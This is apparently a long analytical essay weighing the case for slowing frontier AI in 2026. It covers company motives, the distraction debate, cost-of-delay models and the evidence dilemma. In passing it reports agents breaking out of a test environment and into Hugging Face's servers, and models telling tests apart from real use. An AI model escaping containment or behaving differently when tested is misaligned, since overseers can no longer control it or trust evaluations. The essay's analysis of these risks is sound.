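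Sacks went further in September, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for the harm their defective products cause.

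He has a point about liability. If government approval protected a company from lawsuits, the company would gain a great deal and the people it harmed would lose. His complaint about antitrust is weaker. Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies that followed his advice together might need the exemption he wants to refuse them. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers to the others.

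Most of the industry's political money also seems to go toward opposing regulation. Dowd (2025), in *If you’re not worried about AI, time to take another look*, wrote that Silicon Valley super PACs, political funds with no spending limit, had more than $200 million to target politicians who did not fully support AI. That is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide plot to get regulated. It is much weaker evidence against such a motive at Anthropic, which could profit from rules that its competitors oppose.

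Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. The company is preparing to sell shares, has made a profit for two quarters in a row, and talks of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would leave Anthropic in front.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that the commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He objects to the industry policing itself, and does not conclude that the government should leave AI alone. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. If critics worry that companies will write the rules for their own benefit, the obvious remedy is to have someone else write them.

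### How much a motive should count

Bayes' rule shows how a motive can weaken a warning as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI poses a real danger of catastrophe. An independent scientist might issue a public warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Her warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises your estimate to 40%. The head of a company that profits from sounding dangerous might issue the same warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. His warning raises your estimate only to about 11%.

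If he would give the same warning whatever the facts were, the warning is no evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall only if he is less likely to warn people when the danger is real, and greed doesn't have that effect.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes that "the question is not whether they are right, since they are not", and asks instead why people give such warnings. He suggests that companies and commentators have learned to win attention with stories of apocalypse. His case that they are wrong rests mainly on earlier predictions of disaster that failed, such as mass famine. He also cites a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, whereas Covid-19 killed 7 million. But that figure counts only confirmed deaths.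 The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis suggests.

Reassurances about AI deserve as much skepticism as warnings, because the people offering them can have a financial interest too. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he complained about speculative predictions, and venture capitalists like Sacks and Andreessen work in a business that gains from light regulation. Their interests don't show whether AI is dangerous, and neither do those of Amodei and Altman.

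Warnings from people with little to sell deserve more weight. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that he told the BBC a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also issued a warning, which Huamani (2026) reported alongside Coxon's resignation. Many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were academics, politicians and philanthropists with no AI company to promote.

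Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, while earlier researchers who resigned over safety, according to Mills, had presumably kept theirs. But there are other rewards. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) pointed out that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, became famous overnight and will now have more careers to choose from. Academics and campaigners benefit from attention too. Witnesses with no interest at all are very hard to find, so at some point one has to examine the claims themselves.

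A speaker's motives matter less when other people can check the claim. Thickstun may be right about why OpenAI likes to talk about dangerous models, but the break-in left traces on another company's servers. A prediction of extinction can't be checked that way, so a reader who relies on the speaker's word has good reason to ask what the speaker gains. Samrat X and Sharma say that the heads of AI companies may be trying to fool us all and that AI may still kill us all.

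### Which present harms the critics mean

The charge that warnings distract from present harms would matter even if every warning were sincere. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls talk of extinction a diversion by the same people who pour money into AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues report similar complaints from Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, who would rather discuss misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. In 2023 Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

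Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious because they came as people on the left and the right were uniting against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. Whatever the executives believe, she argues, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid discussing this opposition or military AI.

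Critics disagree about which present harms matter most. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wanted policymakers to focus on cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The article objects that this list, too, neglects people in poorer countries, where misinformation can do more damage.

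Researchers have measured some of the harms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This doesn't mean AI destroyed 19% of those jobs. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that other factors also contributed.

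The evidence on classrooms is also mixed. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 30 instructors at a US university, found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. But *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported a trial in which eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. Google makes the tutor it tested, so its motives are a reason to discount this result too.

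Other harms are much harder to count. Someone whose job application a biased program rejects may never find out why, and nobody keeps a count of such cases. But courts have started to assign responsibility. Newport reports that a German court ruled in June 2026 that companies operating language models are liable for the text the models produce.

### An experiment on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through a commercial survey platform and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

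In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing quality the same across groups. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

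The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested many hypotheses, and with enough tests some results will look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
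| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it but did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. In Study 1, they became slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. In Study 3, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

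The only result that supports the critics is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2. It was clearly significant before the adjustment but just misses the usual 0.05 threshold after it. The larger Study 3 did not replicate the drop. The published figures imply that Study 3 is compatible with a drop of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not with one of 0.42. So if reading these headlines distracts people, the effect is probably small.

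Hoes puts the conclusion modestly in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiment tested the effect of one short reading session, and participants were then asked about immediate harms by name. Nobody prompts people this way outside an experiment, and a person could remain just as worried about biased software but hear less about it because the newspaper gave the space to Coxon.

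*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason to doubt that warnings of doom are a good way to win over the public. The researchers, who work for advocacy and communications groups, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems raise concern about AI. They argue that years of warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting movement.

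### Laws, money and news coverage

Hoes and Gilardi studied individuals, but the more serious version of the charge is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also notes that their result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains how warnings of extinction could distract from present harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a dramatic subject can crowd out the rest. On this argument, if extinction becomes a global priority, surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers must get less attention. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president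 at Google, which has its own reasons to prefer that AI not be regulated like nuclear power, but the mechanism is plausible regardless.

The legislative record up to 2024 shows little sign that attention to catastrophic risk crowded out work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit did concentrate on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues excuse this on the grounds that international meetings tend to take up global problems, much as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so their assessment isn't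 neutral either.

Voters have been hard to distract too. Less than two months after Lennard worried that talk of doom would draw attention away from data centres, Americans voted on 41 local measures about them in 10 states. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), they sided against the data centres almost every time. We can't know how they would have voted without the September warnings, and fear of AI in general may even have added to the opposition.

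The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement. The yearly amount rose. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, and a few grants can't show how much critics of present harms would have raised if nobody had been talking about extinction.

The charge seems most likely to be right about news coverage. An editor who leads the front page with a warning about the end of the world can't also lead it with a story about a misleading military intelligence report like the one Biddle described. Researchers could test this by counting stories about deepfakes, surveillance or workplace AI in the weeks before and after Coxon's post, adjusting for the total amount of AI news. Until someone does, Marcus's complaint that melodrama "sucks away attention" from cybercrime and deepfake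 pornography remains a reasonable guess.

The two agendas do sometimes conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of a law stopping developers from publishing their models for anyone to download. It might keep a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to inspect the technology and for small companies to compete with large ones. A law that keeps AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons involves no such trade-off, and Richards and colleagues expect everyone could support it.

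Whether attention should move from present harms to extinction depends on how probable extinction is. Richards and colleagues compare it to an asteroid strike, on which governments rightly spend little. But the philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next hundred years at about 1 in a million. Hinton's 10% is 100,000 times as high. Someone who accepts Hinton's figure will think extinction is the neglected problem, while someone who thinks the risk is closer to that of an asteroid will agree with the critics.

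## The argument that slowing AI costs lives and prosperity

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Behind the rhetoric is a sound idea, that delaying a useful technology can cause deaths. If a drug would save 100 people a day, a regulator who approves it a year late lets 36,500 people die. Their families will never know that the delay was to blame. Patients killed by a bad drug can be identified, so a regulator who fears headlines will tend to be too cautious.

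Nick Bostrom makes a similar case far more carefully, which is surprising because his own book did so much to spread fear of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He rejects the comparison between building a superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient today, but without it the disease soon will.

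Andreessen also argues that a country that slows down will fall behind its rivals. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI. How much a country would lose depends on how long it pauses and what its rivals do. If a country with a six-month lead paused for 90 days while its rival kept going, it would lose half its lead. If it paused for five years, it would end up four and a half years behind. If the rival paused too, the country would keep its lead, so this is an argument against pausing alone or trusting a rival that might cheat. It also assumes that the winner can control what it builds, so it doesn't show that a country would benefit from being first to build a misaligned AI.

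### Benefits already measured

Self-driving cars come closest to proving Andreessen's point. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles in the same places. By that estimate, Waymo's rate was 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower.

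Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal safety regulator, whoever was at fault. The human figure comes from police reports, excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

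Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the list of crashes so others can check it. Sober people in equally new cars would presumably do better than the average driver, so Waymo's advantage over them is probably smaller. The 271 million miles are also too few to show much about deaths alone, because ordinary American driving over that distance would lead to only about three deaths.

These numbers let us estimate the harm from delay, even though nobody can name the victims. Waymo's cars avoided about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, so a rule that kept them from driving 10 million miles would lead to about 31 more injury crashes. But few people who want to slow AI down have self-driving taxis in mind, and a pause on training more powerful general models would leave Waymo's existing cars on the road.

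The evidence from science is weaker. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of this time back into research. Nobody timed them, though, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved since, but self-reports may still be unreliable. *AI in Science* has 18 authors, 15 of whom list Google or Google DeepMind among their affiliations.

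Even if the seven hours are real, they don't translate directly into discoveries. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Thinking of drugs faster doesn't help patients much if laboratories are already too full to test them. The scientists also spend some of the time they save checking the AI's work, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

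Education has better-designed studies but more confusing results. The trials in Sierra Leone and at a US university showed that an AI tutor can raise students' results or lower them. In a third trial, it made almost no difference. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen students used Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during their daily remedial maths sessions. They seldom used the tutor, which coached them instead of handing out answers. Barshay (2026) described the problem in a headline, *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*. The students made small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor.

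Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, which may explain part of the difference. Other research doesn't help much. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. In those 20, students did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it.

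None of this shows that AI will cure cancer. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, reports that 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) pointed out, these 250 people were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so the figure measures their expectations and not what AI has done. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) promises "the most magical stretch of history" and supports his optimism largely with employment figures, which at best show that AI has not yet put many people out of work.

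Forecasts like these may well come true. But a critic who demands direct evidence of catastrophe and then counts future cures as losses caused by delay is applying a stricter standard of evidence to predicted harms than to predicted benefits.

### How much risk a longer life could justify

Bostrom's argument depends on forecast benefits, and he says exactly what he is assuming. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, so that people could expect to live another 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

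(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. That is the break-even point for someone who cares only about their expected number of years, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept a 97% risk. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. The figure also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

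Bostrom also models when to launch, not just whether to, because safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. Each year of waiting lowers the risk, but some people die before the launch. If research progresses very slowly, waiting gains little and an early launch is better, while if it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough. The best delay in his basic model is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

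Suppose the risk is 20% and a year of research would reduce it to 18%. In Bostrom's model, everyone has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. A launch today gives each person an 80% chance of reaching the long life. Waiting a year gives them a 97.5% chance of still being alive and then an 82% chance of a safe launch, for a combined chance of about 80%. On these assumptions, the delay makes no difference.

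But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. A constant annual death rate of 2.5% matches the average lifespan but overstates deaths in the first year more than threefold. With the real death rate, waiting a year gives each person a 99.25% × 82%, or about 81.4%, chance of surviving, which is better than launching now. His models therefore probably overstate the harm of short delays.

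His advice is also more cautious than the 97% suggests. He wants developers to move quickly until they have a sufficiently capable system, then pause before deploying it fully, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, but his paper is not an argument against all pauses.

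Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive now. Among them, the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from haste, while the young and comfortable would lose less by waiting. When he posted the paper online, Bostrom stressed that it leaves out other important factors. In 2003 he had argued that, if future generations count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk.

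The mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". He mentions in *full speed ahead* (2026) that he is 58, so he is not one of the young people with decades to spare, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking to become much richer. He imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times that person's annual consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption. The growth is worth 10%, so the AI is worth running. If the risk were 2% a year, the equivalent loss would be 12%, and it would be better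 never to turn the AI on.

As people get richer, they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. Economists use a number, γ, to describe how fast the value of an extra dollar falls. When someone's income doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, people should stop it when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the risk then cancels out the growth. If γ is 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they reach it after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

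In a second version of the model, all the danger comes when people first turn the AI on. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which using the AI is still worthwhile.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
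| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite income hardly raises the limit on acceptable risk, because money can add only so much to a life. Extra years are different, since a second century of life might be nearly as good as the first. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and adds a 1% annual death rate, so halving the death rate reduces the total from 2% to 1.5%. That makes the future a third more valuable, which would justify a risk of up to 25% even if nobody got any richer.

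The case for speed therefore depends much more on cures than on wealth. Someone who thinks γ is at least 2 and expects AI to make people rich without lengthening their lives should find Hinton's 10% chance of extinction far too high to accept, but a person who expects AI to halve the death rate could accept it.

Jones calls his yearly risk figures of 1% and 2% "completely made up". He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and admits many people would disagree. Above all, the table compares using AI now with never using it. Jones says it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in a post about *The AI Dilemma*. After he corrected an error in his code in 2025, some pauses were worthwhile in the model.

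### A 90-day wait and a five-year halt

People use "slowing down" for policies that would do very different amounts of harm. To compare them, suppose a rule delays an AI system that would prevent some share of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, and each day of delay postpones this benefit by a day. The number of deaths resulting from the delay is then the number of days it lasts, times 170,000, times that share.

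*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a forecast that AI and other automation will add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to yearly US growth. To calculate the economic cost, the last row of the table uses the low end of that range and a $30 trillion economy.

| Cost of the delay | 90-day wait | Five-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, if the AI would prevent 1% of all deaths | 153,000 | 3.1 million |
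| Deaths, if it would prevent 10% | 1.5 million | 31 million |
| Deaths, if it would prevent all of them | 15.3 million | 310 million |
| US output lost per year until the economy catches up | $44 billion | $900 billion |

The halt does about 20 times as much harm as the wait. But in the 10% case, even the wait leads to more deaths than road crashes cause worldwide in a year.

The assumption that each day of waiting delays the benefits by a day probably overstates the harm of a short wait. New drugs need years of clinical trials, as Bostrom acknowledges, and scientists could keep using existing models in the meantime. But short waits can add up. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and four 90-day waits would total almost a year.

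The table also leaves out how much each delay would improve safety. A five-year halt would be worthwhile if it prevented extinction, and even a 90-day wait would be a waste if it achieved nothing. All else being equal, the halt has a much higher action threshold than the wait, meaning the lowest probability of disaster at which a precaution does more good than harm.

### Nuclear power and golden rice

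Critics of regulation often compare slowing AI to slowing nuclear power, which they say cost lives. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, even including Chernobyl and Fukushima. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced them was killing about 1,100 people a year.

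This is strong evidence that too much caution can kill, but it is a weaker guide to what to do about superintelligence. When Germany made its decision, the world had run hundreds of reactors for decades and had already seen very bad accidents, so anyone could compare the death tolls. There is no such record for machines more capable than people. Waymo's taxis are a much closer match for nuclear power, since they have a record and the alternative, human drivers, is known to be dangerous.

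Golden rice is another popular example. Its inventors genetically modified rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. They announced the first version in 2000. In 2014 Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing the rice.

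That estimate assumes the rice was ready and its opponents held it back. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders were still struggling to get good yields from it. The first version also contained too little beta-carotene. Anyone who blames regulators for a delay has to show that the product would otherwise have worked, which is even harder for cures that nobody has discovered yet.

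Some delays have also saved people. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide in 1960 because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug went on to injure about 10,000 babies, very few of them in the United States.

### Waiting in order to learn

Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide was dangerous, but she waited because she could learn more before the damage was done. Acemoglu and Lensman build an economic model on the same idea. In their model, AI speeds up growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if the disaster comes, some industries can't go back to their old methods. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of language models even after discovering that the models harm learning.

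The best policy in the model is to adopt AI gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so more industries can switch. In one numerical example, the chance that AI is disastrous starts at 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. The estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Half the industries using AI when disaster strikes can't stop using it, and the damage is one to five times what they produce. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

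In this model, a more productive AI should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a short delay hardly affects them. In industries where the possible damage is small compared with what AI produces, faster growth is instead a reason for faster adoption, so the model does not support delaying safe self-driving taxis for 40 years.

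Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. One especially doubtful assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses AI. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that if people learn about harms mainly by using AI, it is generally better to adopt it faster, because both the benefits and the problems then appear sooner. This holds especially if people can reverse the decision later. The tutor trials support this argument, since nobody could have found out in a computer laboratory that children in Tennessee would ignore Khanmigo.

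Gans's argument works for mistakes that people can survive and correct. Truong and colleagues trace part of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to this point. If Yampolskiy is right that even a few kinds of failure allow no second chance, people need to learn about those before deploying the system.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise. A regulator would first decide whether developers may release a system immediately or must test it under restrictions, and would then use the test results to approve or withdraw it. This gives people some of the experience Gans wants at less risk, but only if the system stays inside the test, which OpenAI's agents did not do.

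Andreessen's point deserves an answer because some people would die waiting for a delayed cure, and their loss would be as final as any other. But the survivors and everyone born later would still get the cure, while after an extinction nobody would. This reasoning favours a short delay but counts against a halt that nobody knows how to end, because a permanent ban would also lose the benefits for good.

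## The case for acting before there is proof

### The evidence dilemma

Nobody can judge whether slowing AI is worth the lost benefits without some idea of how dangerous AI is, but AI improves faster than evidence about its dangers accumulates. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

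More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which summarizes the evidence and recommends no particular policy. Two of its writers evidently agreed on the summary despite disagreeing about what to do. Stephen Casper thinks demands for evidence are holding back useful regulation, while Rishi Bommasani wants strong evidence before governments commit themselves.

Amodei (2026), one of the leading people warning about AI risk, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI down "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are much more useful to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A critic might reply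 that in 2029 someone will say the 2026 models were also too primitive to teach us much.

Waiting is dangerous mostly because AI is advancing so quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If that pace held and a law took two years to pass, agents could by then handle tasks nine times as long as when it was drafted. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, illustrates how slowly political institutions move by comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

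The evidence may also be getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In 2025, several companies could not rule out after testing that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added extra safeguards. They took this precaution without proof of danger and were still able to release the models.

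### When the first proof would be the disaster

Demanding direct evidence of human extinction before acting means never acting, because nobody would be left to act once that evidence existed. Direct evidence of a permanent loss of control would also come too late, because the survivors couldn't reverse it.

Physicists at Los Alamos took a catastrophic risk seriously without direct evidence for it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't try it on a small scale, so they relied on calculations. They found that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and went ahead with the test.

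The argument that proof would come too late can be made about any imagined danger. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Proof of that would also have come too late. If a hundred such fears each justified spending 1% of the world's income, nothing would be left for anything else. The argument explains why direct evidence is missing, but it doesn't make the danger more probable, so someone who gave an AI catastrophe a 1% chance before hearing it should still give it a 1% chance afterwards.

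This reply is correct, so the warners need other evidence to set AI apart from the collider. Physicists could answer the fear of black holes by pointing out that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's particles have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. They could answer the fear about the atmosphere with well-tested physics. Nobody has an answer of either kind for superintelligence. That makes its danger harder to rule out than the other two, but the warners can't show by calculation that it is real, either.

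Many people who warn of catastrophe conclude that AI developers should have to prove their systems safe, as drug companies must. History offers some support for the opposite approach, which is to write rules after problems appear. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, points out that machines surpassed people at flying, driving and chess without an existential crisis. Licences, air traffic control and seat belts came years after people began driving and flying, once they knew what could go wrong. But this precedent, like Gans's case for learning from use, applies only if people are still alive after an accident to write better rules.

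A clean record can also mislead people about rare disasters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Even if each launch had a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen 39% of the time.

But critics can use Challenger too, because there was direct evidence of the danger. Engineers had found damage to the rocket seals after earlier shuttle flights, and several of them argued against the launch the night before, but managers overruled them. Many AI disasters would probably give some warning as well, such as a failed attack or an escape that did little harm. Amodei treats the Hugging Face break-in as such a warning. He thinks agents with similar aims and greater capabilities could have caused catastrophic damage.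 Anyone who agrees with him can't also say that the first sign of losing control would be the catastrophe itself.

### Evidence short of proof

People who warn of catastrophic AI risk have indirect evidence, as courts do when they convict someone of a murder that nobody saw. They point to the growing capabilities of AI, the lack of a known method for controlling systems more capable than people, and the developers' own admissions.

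Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because AI agents now handled much of that work. But a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers gave agents very little high-level planning to do.

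The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was unimpressed by similar figures from Anthropic. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, he said that the growing share of code written by AI showed that the technology was helpful, and that he didn't "really see the cause for concern". He said this in June, before the Hugging Face break-in and before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Part of his objection still holds, because a capability trend is good evidence that AI will soon be able to do more but almost no evidence about whether AI systems will turn on people.

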